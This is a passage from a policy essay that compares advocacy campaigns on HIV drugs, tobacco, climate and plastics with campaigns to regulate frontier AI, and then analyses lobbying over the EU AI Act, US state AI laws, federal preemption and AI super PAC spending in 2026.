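That November, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not stop countries from protecting public health. Each government could decide when to issue compulsory licences and what counted as a health emergency, and the least developed countries got until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines. Sell's *Reframing the Issue* studies the coalition of developing countries behind the declaration, which gained more than its economic weight would suggest. The coalition presented TRIPS as a matter of health rather than trade,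 and its members resisted offers that might have split them. They were also lucky in their timing. A few weeks earlier, after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US government had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, which made it hard for it to tell African governments that AIDS was a lesser emergency.

### How much the campaign achieved

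Kapstein and Busby argue in *Antiretrovirals as Merit Goods* that AIDS activists built a market for antiretroviral drugs by working on supply and demand together. They encouraged generics firms to enter the market and patent holders to charge poor countries less, and then persuaded governments to pay for the drugs. Donors created the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the next year President George W. Bush announced a $15 billion programme. About 400,000 people in poorer countries were receiving treatment at the end of 2003, and about four million were five years later.

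Balkan Sahin attributes the softening of the patent rules to changes in the global distribution of power and the rise of generics companies, as well as to the work of NGOs. The timing supports the role of generics companies, since competition from India and Brazil had already pushed the average branded price of the combination down from $10,439 to under $1,000 in 2000, before the court case ended. But the generics companies needed countries that could legally import their drugs and someone to pay for them, and the campaign helped with both.

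A low price was not enough by itself. Diarrhoea killed more people than AIDS in 2004 (1.81 million against 1.51 million) and has cheap treatments, yet no comparable campaign or fund followed. Kapstein and Busby attribute much of the difference to the breadth of the AIDS coalition. The singer Bono and the evangelist Franklin Graham won over religious conservatives, including Senator Jesse Helms, who had long opposed foreign aid. Campaigners also agreed on one demand, access to treatment, and politicians could count the patients whose treatment they had funded.

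The campaign also won a concession that cost the patent holders little. Africa accounted for only about 1 per cent of world drug sales, so companies could cut prices there and keep charging Americans and Europeans as before. They gave way once continuing to fight had become expensive.

### Backsliding

In *Lessons for Other Campaigns*, Kapstein and Busby (2013) set out five conditions for changing a market:

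- The market is open to challenge, because a few firms dominate it or its rules are new.
- Campaigners have a compelling frame.
- They agree on what they want.
- The cost of their demand is low, or they can make inaction costly.
- Institutions exist to keep the change in place afterwards.

They illustrate the last condition with ivory. A trade ban took effect in 1990 and seemed to work, but it let people keep selling ivory they claimed predated the ban. Demand grew as incomes rose in China, and by 2011 poachers were killing as many as 25,000 to 30,000 elephants a year.

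The access campaign had mixed results in this respect. The Global Fund was a lasting institution with its own budget, but the new freedom over patents depended on whether governments would risk using it. From the early 2000s the United States wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries, which had no coalition to protect them. When Thailand issued compulsory licences for an HIV drug and a heart drug in 2007, the American company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell new medicines there, and the US government put Thailand on a list of countries with poor patent protection. Trade negotiators agreed in 2003 that countries without drug factories could import generics made under licence, but only Rwanda managed to do so over nearly two decades.

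South Africa shows how little a legal victory can change on its own. Its president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and the government still did not offer treatment widely after the drug companies withdrew their lawsuit. The Treatment Action Campaign had to sue the government, and the public treatment programme only started after 2003.

The patent question returned with Covid-19, when India and South Africa asked in October 2020 for a broad waiver covering vaccines, tests and treatments. Twenty months later they got a narrow waiver for vaccines only, after most people in rich countries had been vaccinated. This time the companies were defending sales in their main markets, and no Indian firm was offering the newest vaccines at a thirtieth of the price.

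Funding was also fragile. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and many HIV clinics closed or cut their services within weeks. Campaigners had changed drug prices and aid budgets more than they had changed the patent system, and a single donor could quickly undo much of the change in aid.

### The tobacco convention

Tobacco campaigners could not offer a cheaper version of the product, since they wanted people to stop using it. They had three other advantages.

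The first was the forum, the WHO, where governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and are usually represented by their health ministries. Health ministries were concerned about lung cancer, while trade or agriculture ministries might have given more weight to cigarette exports and jobs. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former Norwegian prime minister, made the treaty a priority when she took over the WHO in 1998. Finance ministries were less of an obstacle than they might have been, because the World Bank concluded in 1999 that higher tobacco taxes would raise revenue and eliminate few jobs in most countries.

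The second was the industry's internal documents. American states had sued the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and settlements in 1998 forced the companies to publish millions of pages of these documents. They showed that executives had known for decades that smoking was addictive and deadly while denying it in public. A committee of experts used them to investigate the WHO, and reported in 2000 that tobacco companies had secretly paid supposedly independent consultants to undermine its work.

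This made the third advantage possible, which was to exclude the industry from the negotiations, although companies could testify at public hearings in October 2000. The treaty also requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The exclusion was incomplete, because some governments owned tobacco companies. China's state tobacco monopoly, for example, had officials in the Chinese delegation.

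About 200 campaign groups worked together at the talks and published a daily bulletin that gave a "Dirty Ashtray" award to the delegation they thought most obstructive. INFACT, which had organised the infant formula boycott, also campaigned against the tobacco industry. It had called for a boycott of Kraft's foods because the tobacco company Philip Morris owned Kraft.

Member states of the World Health Organization adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and more than 180 countries have joined. It commits them to health warnings, restrictions on advertising and protection from other people's smoke. The United States signed in 2004 but has never ratified it.

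The treaty's effect on smoking is less certain than its diplomatic success. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 2019, found no sign that the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption had accelerated after 2003. Relative to earlier trends, consumption fell in rich countries but rose in low- and middle-income countries. Companies may have moved their marketing to places where governments were slow to apply the treaty. Even so, campaigners could now cite it in every parliament, and countries that adopted its main measures could expect fewer smokers.

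### Fossil fuels

Climate campaigners have some of the same advantages. Since 2015, journalists and researchers have used company documents to show that Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed doubt. Environment ministries usually want stronger rules. But governments have never excluded the oil industry from the UN climate talks, and they own several of the largest producers.

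Campaigners at Kick Big Polluters Out counted 103 companies and industry groups attending the COP31 summit in Antalya in November 2026 that had records of obstructing climate policy (*Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks*, 2026). The figure includes technology, farming and food businesses as well as fossil fuel companies, and attendance does not prove influence. Pressure over access has had some effect. European governments brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists than before, though France and Belgium still gave places to some (Sabido, *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, 2026).

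Kapstein and Busby predicted in 2013 that climate campaigners would struggle. Emissions come from power stations, cars, farms and forests, so converting a small group of firms would not change the whole market. Moving away from fossil fuels had early, visible costs, whereas much of the damage from climate change lay in the future. Warnings of a global crisis made some people feel that nothing could be done. The movement had once agreed on binding emissions targets, but it divided after that approach failed to win over the United States.

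The COP31 talks ended without an overarching agreement for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009, Heilprin (2026) reported in *COP31 collapses over fossil fuels as global divisions deepen*. Nearly 200 countries decide by consensus, and the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept a proposed text that did not mention fossil fuels. A late reference to phasing out fossil fuels was too veiled to satisfy them, according to *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

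Who was to blame is disputed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. They report that many developing countries would have adopted the text despite its weakness on finance, but that the EU wrecked it by insisting on its own wording. Countries did agree on 36 other agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

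That same weekend in Geneva, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons chose to compromise, but their concessions to Russia won only a mandate to draft a text that may never bind anyone. The climate negotiators kept their principle and left without a main agreement. Under a consensus rule, a determined producer can block the willing majority whether or not the majority compromises.

The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, partly because Germany and then China subsidised them. Environmental movements had pushed for the German subsidies, but campaigners could not have negotiated such a fall in price at the climate talks. Solar power has begun to undercut fossil fuels in electricity generation, as generics undercut branded HIV drugs. However, it became cheap too late to prevent a lot of warming, and it has so far done little to replace fossil fuels in aviation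 or steelmaking.

### Plastics

The campaign for a plastics treaty was still going on in December 2026. Talks began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). They missed that deadline in South Korea and collapsed in Geneva in August 2025.

The main dispute is over how much plastic the world makes. About 100 countries want the treaty to address rising production. The United States, Saudi Arabia, other oil producers and the manufacturers oppose limits and prefer to concentrate on managing waste. Nearly all plastic is made from oil and gas, so an oil state that expects to sell less petrol has a strong interest in selling more plastic.

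Julio Cordano, the chair of the plastics treaty talks, has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude production, or only the amount produced, from the treaty. It also includes a statement that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* quotes Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, who said the document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The American industry association called it a positive step but still opposes rules on the chemicals in plastic. Cordano replied that everyone must be able to accept the treaty in the end.

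Campaigners had already warned in August that the treaty text was getting weaker, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). They have also had less chance to influence it, because some of the restarted discussions are private. In Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*, supporters of a strong treaty complain that they are being excluded. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, but the EU has ruled out a treaty that deals only with waste, and the oil producers have ruled out one that goes much further.

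### What separated the winners from the losers

| | HIV drugs | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Plastics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper substitute** | Generics | None needed, since quitting saves money | Solar and wind for electricity, less for other uses | For some packaging |
| **Divisions among companies** | Generics firms against patent holders | Philip Morris accepted some regulation, most rivals did not | Renewable energy firms against oil and coal | Some consumer brands want common rules, plastics makers resist limits |
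| **Discredited industry** | Yes, after suing South Africa | Yes, through its own documents | Partly | Partly |
| **Friendly ministry** | Health | Health | Environment, usually weaker than energy and finance | Environment, with the same weakness |
| **Cost to states** | A few billion dollars of aid a year | Low, as taxes bring in revenue | Very high, above all for producers | High for oil producers |

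Four campaigns are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but the two successful ones had a discredited opponent, a supportive ministry and a bearable cost. Fossil fuel companies have lost much of their reputation but still benefit from governments that depend on them, so shaming companies seems to achieve little where the cost to states is high. Kapstein and Busby also identify cost as perhaps the hardest condition for campaigners to change, because they can rewrite a message or settle a quarrel but can't remove existing power stations.

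### Frontier AI compared with these industries

Frontier AI is clearly an easier target for campaigners than fossil fuels in one respect. Few companies train the leading models and most of the rules are new, so the market is about as open to challenge as the market for HIV drugs, by Kapstein and Busby's first condition.

A substitute for AI models is harder to find. Hundreds of millions of people use them and would fight a campaign to take them away. A halt to training, however, would leave existing models running, so users would give up only future improvements. An accountant might hardly notice, but a cancer researcher could lose a great deal, and governments that hope for faster growth would notice most.

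Cheap copies helped the AIDS campaign, but their equivalents would hinder a campaign to restrain AI developers. The AIDS campaigners wanted patients to have access to medicines, which Indian generics provided, and every new supplier helped. The nearest equivalents in AI are models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. If the leading American developers accepted limits, their customers could switch to these models, so the campaign would have to bring every supplier under the rules.

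Some leading AI companies have asked for limits, which is unusual. The 1987 ozone treaty is a hopeful precedent. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support international limits when it expected to be able to sell replacements. Philip Morris is a less encouraging precedent. It backed American regulation of cigarettes in 2009, and its competitors complained that restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader's share. AI developers' motives are similarly mixed. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it has an interest in a rule that binds everybody, and perhaps also in one that small competitors can't afford to follow. Campaigners can use a company's support for a common rule without letting it write the exemptions.

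The AI industry is also much less discredited than tobacco was. The tobacco industry's internal documents were so damaging because they showed that executives knew one thing and told smokers another. AI executives have said publicly that their products might be catastrophic, so there is less to expose, at least about the risk of extinction. Lawsuits could still turn up damaging evidence about particular harms, such as what a company knew about chatbots and suicidal teenagers.

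Keeping AI companies out of negotiations would also be harder to justify than keeping tobacco companies out. Diplomats could write a rule about warning labels without cigarette makers' help, but they would need developers to explain what a frontier model can do and how to test it. A workable compromise would let companies answer technical questions in public while barring them from national delegations and drafting sessions.

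AI campaigners have no ministry on their side in the way that tobacco campaigners had health ministries. The ministries in charge of digital policy are usually also responsible for attracting the industry. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, but both governments removed "safety" from the names in 2025, and neither institute can forbid a release. Ministries for children, labour or health may support rules within their own fields. Security agencies have more power, but they are also customers of the AI industry. If governments create the international institution that twenty leaders proposed in September 2026, who represents each country there could matter as much as the institution's formal powers.

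The remaining condition is cost, which divides the campaigners' demands more sharply than the others do. Independent tests and incident reports are cheap compared with training a frontier model, so companies might accept them to protect a much larger business, as drug makers did when they cut prices in Africa. A moratorium would threaten that larger business and hurt investors and a good part of the American stock market. It also becomes more expensive with every new data centre, much as climate policy did with every new coal plant.

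AIDS campaigners lowered the cost of treatment before they asked for the largest commitments. Brazil had shown that treatment worked, and Cipla had announced its price, before donors promised billions. The equivalent for AI would be a few governments running a shared testing system and showing that it catches dangerous models without delaying the others much. Researchers would also have to develop cheap ways to check that a rival is not secretly training a larger model. A halt to AI development would still be expensive, but finance ministers could compare the industry's figures with an estimate based on evidence.

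## Lobbying contests over AI laws in Europe and the United States

Testing and reporting rules for frontier models are law in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. No treaty forum has produced anything as binding. Legislatures decide by majority, so companies had to persuade many politicians rather than one friendly government with a veto, and they often succeeded, sometimes after the law had passed.

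### What the European coalition won

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the draft then went to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. In July 2023, as the two began negotiating a final text, 150 organisations published joint demands, reported in EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). They wanted lawmakers to give more power to people affected by AI, limit its use by police and border authorities, and resist industry lobbying.

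In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), nine of the groups compared the result with what they had asked for. The table sorts their main findings.

| Demand | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make high-risk systems accessible to people with disabilities | Required | Won |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems | Required of some users, who must list risks but need not consult the people affected | Partly won |
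| Make users of high-risk systems register them publicly | Public bodies must, private companies need not, and police and border entries stay secret | Partly won |
| Let people complain and get explanations | They can, but campaign groups cannot complain for them | Partly won |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned at work and in schools, allowed for police and border authorities | Partly won |
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Banned with exceptions for police | Partly won |
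| Ban facial recognition on recorded footage | Allowed, with safeguards the groups call easy to evade | Lost |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Blanket exemption | Lost |
| Stop companies deciding for themselves that a system is not high-risk | They may decide, but usually have to register their reasons | Lost |
| Stop exports of systems that are banned in the EU | Exports allowed | Lost |

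The groups were assessing their own campaign, but two of the partial wins are fairly good evidence of influence. The Commission's draft did not require fundamental rights assessments, and it required only the makers of high-risk systems to register them. The coalition demanded the assessments and a wider registration requirement, and Parliament had adopted both by the time negotiations began. Some members of Parliament would probably have wanted these changes anyway.

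Governments caused many of the defeats. During the long final negotiations, the coalition used an open letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, to accuse member states and security companies of pressing for police exemptions. Parliament had supported much broader bans, but it needed the Council's agreement, and interior ministries wanted to use the technology. The coalition blames industry mainly for the rule that lets companies classify their own systems.

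### The fight over general-purpose models

In its assessment, the coalition barely mentions frontier models, except to welcome a duty to document their energy use. A partly different group of campaigners fought over the rules for these models.

The Commission's draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, so it largely didn't cover models with no fixed purpose. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that wanted to close this gap, and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 made it much harder to ignore. In June 2023, Parliament voted for binding duties on the makers of these models.

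That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules, arguing that strict ones would leave Europe dependent on American companies. Mistral's advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O. Parliament's negotiators, civil society groups and prominent AI scientists wanted binding rules. An association of smaller technology firms did too, because its members built products on these models and feared being held responsible for faults they could not inspect.

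Parliament and the Council agreed in December 2023 to keep binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them (with some relief for open-source models) and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

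The three governments therefore failed to make the rules voluntary, even though they represented the EU's largest economies. Campaigners contributed to this outcome, but so did Parliament's existing commitment and ChatGPT, which had made the subject urgent a few months before the vote. The negotiators left most of the detail to a later code of practice, which gave companies another chance to influence it.

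Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires developers of the most capable models to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the experts moved it to a set of risks that companies need only consider. The final list thus included most of what safety groups wanted but left out a risk that rights groups cared about. Watchdog groups complained that the drafters held separate workshops with model developers but not with other participants.

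### Defending the law after adoption

Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

Civil society had to campaign again for rules it thought it had secured. More than 130 organisations and experts had already asked the Commission not to reopen the Act. In April 2026, about 40 groups asked legislators to reject the amendments altogether, objecting that the Commission had proposed them without an impact assessment or adequate consultation (EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026)).

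One amendment would have removed the duty to register a system that its maker had decided was not high-risk. That duty was the main public check on the self-classification rule the coalition had failed to stop in 2024. More than 50 organisations and experts, including trade unions, defended it in another letter, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. By mid-April both Parliament and the Council wanted to keep the duty, but they would no longer require companies to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption.

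The campaign did not stop the delay. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The amendments also ban AI systems that produce certain sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. Before the vote, in Amnesty International's *EU: AI Omnibus deal*, the coalition had called the package a step in a "race to the bottom".

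The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Her view suggests that the campaign preserved more than the coalition's verdict implies. But the delay is a loss for anyone whom an unregulated system rejects for a job in the meantime, and it gives companies sixteen more months to ask for another delay.

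The rules on frontier models fared better. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and the office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Postponing these powers would have been awkward because OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks before.

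The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. Campaigners were asking EU leaders at the time to support full enforcement. They have also gained a formal role in the Act's advisory forum, which is now co-chaired by a representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and someone from a Portuguese AI company.

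Enforcement still depends on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began. A small unit can demand documents, but it will struggle to check what several developers tell it about models that change every few months.

### Money and access in Brussels

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to figures from the watchdog groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cited in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, the number of full-time technology lobbyists grew from 699 in 2023 to 890 in 2025, which is more than the 720 members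 of the European Parliament.

A later figure from the same watchdogs, reported in Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, puts the sector's spending in 2026 at €73 million, including €10 million by Meta, €9 million by Amazon and €8 million by Apple. This lower figure does not mean that spending halved, because it comes from a ranking of the largest lobbying budgets, while the earlier figure covers the whole digital industry.

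Both totals rely on what lobbyists declare in an EU register that the watchdogs distrust. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) reports that the watchdogs found at least 12 implausibly high entries among 175 organisations that declared €1 million or more, but they think the overall figures are too low. The budgets cover privacy, competition and online content as well as AI.

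Civil society budgets are harder to add up because most groups also work on other subjects, so meetings give a clearer comparison. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Digital Watch reports that companies declared another 146 lobbying meetings in the first half of 2025.

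Money does not explain every outcome. The industry was already outspending campaigners by a wide margin in 2023, when it lost the argument over binding duties for general-purpose models. Before the Omnibus, however, European leaders had become more worried about economic growth, especially after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules. Many governments now wanted what the lobbyists were asking for. Money still helps, because a company can keep the same lawyers working on a law for five years, while a small charity may have to move its only AI specialist to the next law once the first has passed.

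### Frontier laws in American states

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that was tougher than most of these European rules. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, while OpenAI, Meta, Google and investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

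The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced a weaker version, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require developers to get state approval for their models. Anthropic supported it, partly because leading companies were already publishing such plans voluntarily.

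New York followed that December with the RAISE Act. Its legislature had originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law.

These states matter more than their size suggests. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so its legislature can regulate them directly, whereas the EU's power over them comes mainly from their wish to sell in Europe. But campaigners gave up a lot to get the laws signed. Both governors removed the provisions most likely to stop a dangerous model and kept those that require companies to disclose what they are doing.

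### Attempts to override the states from Washington

Industry groups and their allies then tried to have the federal government override state laws, known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Child safety groups, state attorneys general and several Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

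President Trump tried another route that December, ordering the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has campaigned against such measures. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president cannot cancel state laws. EPIC made a similar objection in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws.

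The pressure may have worked in Colorado, which had passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when they are using AI. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians already had doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

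In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal frontier AI law that would override state laws for three years. A safety group replied that the proposal did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

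After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep stronger rules. A federal law would then be a way to extend the state laws to the whole country rather than a threat to them. Companies would presumably fight it, since a single national rule appeals to them much less if California can still add to it.

### Election spending in 2026

Both sides also raised money to elect sympathetic politicians through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that such committees spent $79 million in support of AI across 68 House and Senate seats.

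| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Main backers** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| **New York primary** | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

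That primary, in June, was the largest contest between them. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat. Bores also remained active on AI policy. In September he joined the sponsors of the California and Illinois laws in calling on developers to agree on a verifiable limit to the pace of AI development.

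After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races, based on filings up to late October. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees favouring the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

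Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican whom Public First had spent $857,426 supporting. Neither network's results are strong evidence of what its money achieved, because candidates who attract millions of dollars also differ from other candidates in many ways.

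Public First is also an odd example of civil society influence, since much of its support comes from a frontier developer. Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred an associated nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the election network. The contest was at least partly between companies. Campaigners got a well-funded ally, which could become a problem if they want a rule that Anthropic opposes.

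### What crossed borders

The European campaign was transnational in membership, since groups from many countries worked on the same text, but nearly all of them lobbied institutions that already governed them. They therefore did not need the "boomerang" strategy of recruiting foreign allies to put pressure on their own governments. Some also had American links. Access Now and the Future of Life Institute work on both sides of the Atlantic, and the European AI & Society Fund, which has supported several groups in the coalition, pools money from foundations, some of them American.

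The campaigns in American states were mostly domestic. The clearest case of coordination is between legislators. Bores and the sponsors of the other two laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), and New York had already borrowed much of California's wording.

Policy ideas spread more widely than organisations did. The safety chapter of the European code centres on the kind of risk plans that companies had promised at the Seoul summit, and California made publishing such plans compulsory. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then helped lead the drafting of the European code. Companies also used foreign precedents, as when OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers that had signed the European code as already complying with California's requirements. A foreign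 rule can therefore help campaigners show that regulation is workable, but it can also help companies argue that further rules are unnecessary.

Brazil's AI bill is a more direct case of borrowing. The lower house approved a light, industry-friendly bill in 2021. After civil society groups objected, the Senate asked a commission of legal experts to write a new text, which became Bill 2338/2023. It uses the EU's approach of stricter rules for riskier systems but also has a chapter on the rights of people affected by AI, which the European coalition had requested but did not get.

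The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, after removing social media recommendation algorithms from its high-risk list. The lower house still had to approve it, and CIVICUS found that companies had increased their pressure on legislators. Campaigners there could copy the European legal model, but companies have less reason to accept costly rules to keep selling in one country, even one with more than 200 million people, than in the EU's 27.

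### Legislatures compared with treaty forums

Campaigners have so far won much more from legislatures with power over developers than from treaty forums. The EU took a little over three years to turn a proposal into binding law, while diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without agreeing to negotiate a binding rule. France, Germany and Italy could not block the EU's duties on general-purpose models by themselves, whereas Russia could stop a mandate to negotiate on weapons almost alone. Legislators also answer to voters. In both settings, campaigners tend to lose influence as the final decision approaches, and the European coalition lost the duty to consult affected people in the last negotiations. But *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, finds that campaigners regain some influence when institutions review the results.

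In the formula for a campaign's effect, these laws do well on coverage but change little. The leading companies already tested their models and published safety plans, so the laws mainly add steps such as reporting incidents that companies would have kept quiet or giving the AI Office information they would have withheld. None of the laws limits how capable a model may become.

The comparison is somewhat biased against treaties, because a disclosure law is easier to pass than a weapons ban. The EU and California also cannot control what Chinese developers build for use in China.

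Laws are also easier to reopen than treaties. Finland left the landmine treaty after more than a decade as a member, but the EU postponed much of its AI law before those parts applied, and Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect. Campaigners who lobby legislatures therefore need money for the years after a vote, when company lawyers are still working on the law but journalists have stopped covering it.

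## Public attention and what turns it into policy

In May 2026, 77 per cent of American voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Two months later, another survey asked voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and fewer than 4 per cent named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

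Both results can be right, because the May poll measured what people think, while the July survey came closer to measuring issue salience, the weight the public gives an issue compared with others. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

### Why companies prefer to be ignored

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of business power on this difference. He studied corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and the managers of large companies mostly got the ones they wanted. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

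When an issue is technical and little noticed, politicians gain nothing by studying it, so they rely on people who already understand it, many of whom work for the companies affected. Ministers leave the drafting to expert committees that include those companies, and journalists who don't know the subject repeat what the companies tell them. Once voters take an interest, a politician can win votes by opposing the companies, and reporters look for other sources. The companies still have their money and expertise, but these give them less influence. Executive pay, for example, is as technical as takeover law, but it angers voters, and managers have found it much harder to keep governments away from it.

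Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, found that quiet politics, his term for lobbying on issues the public doesn't notice, survived the populist decade that followed his earlier book. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, by other scholars, argues that the attention an issue gets depends on what people do, so campaigners can raise it and companies can try to lower it. Research on the EU supports the idea that attention matters. According to The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, citizen groups have an advantage over business in influencing what the EU acts on, but only when the media cover them. Business expertise becomes more useful later, when officials work on the details.

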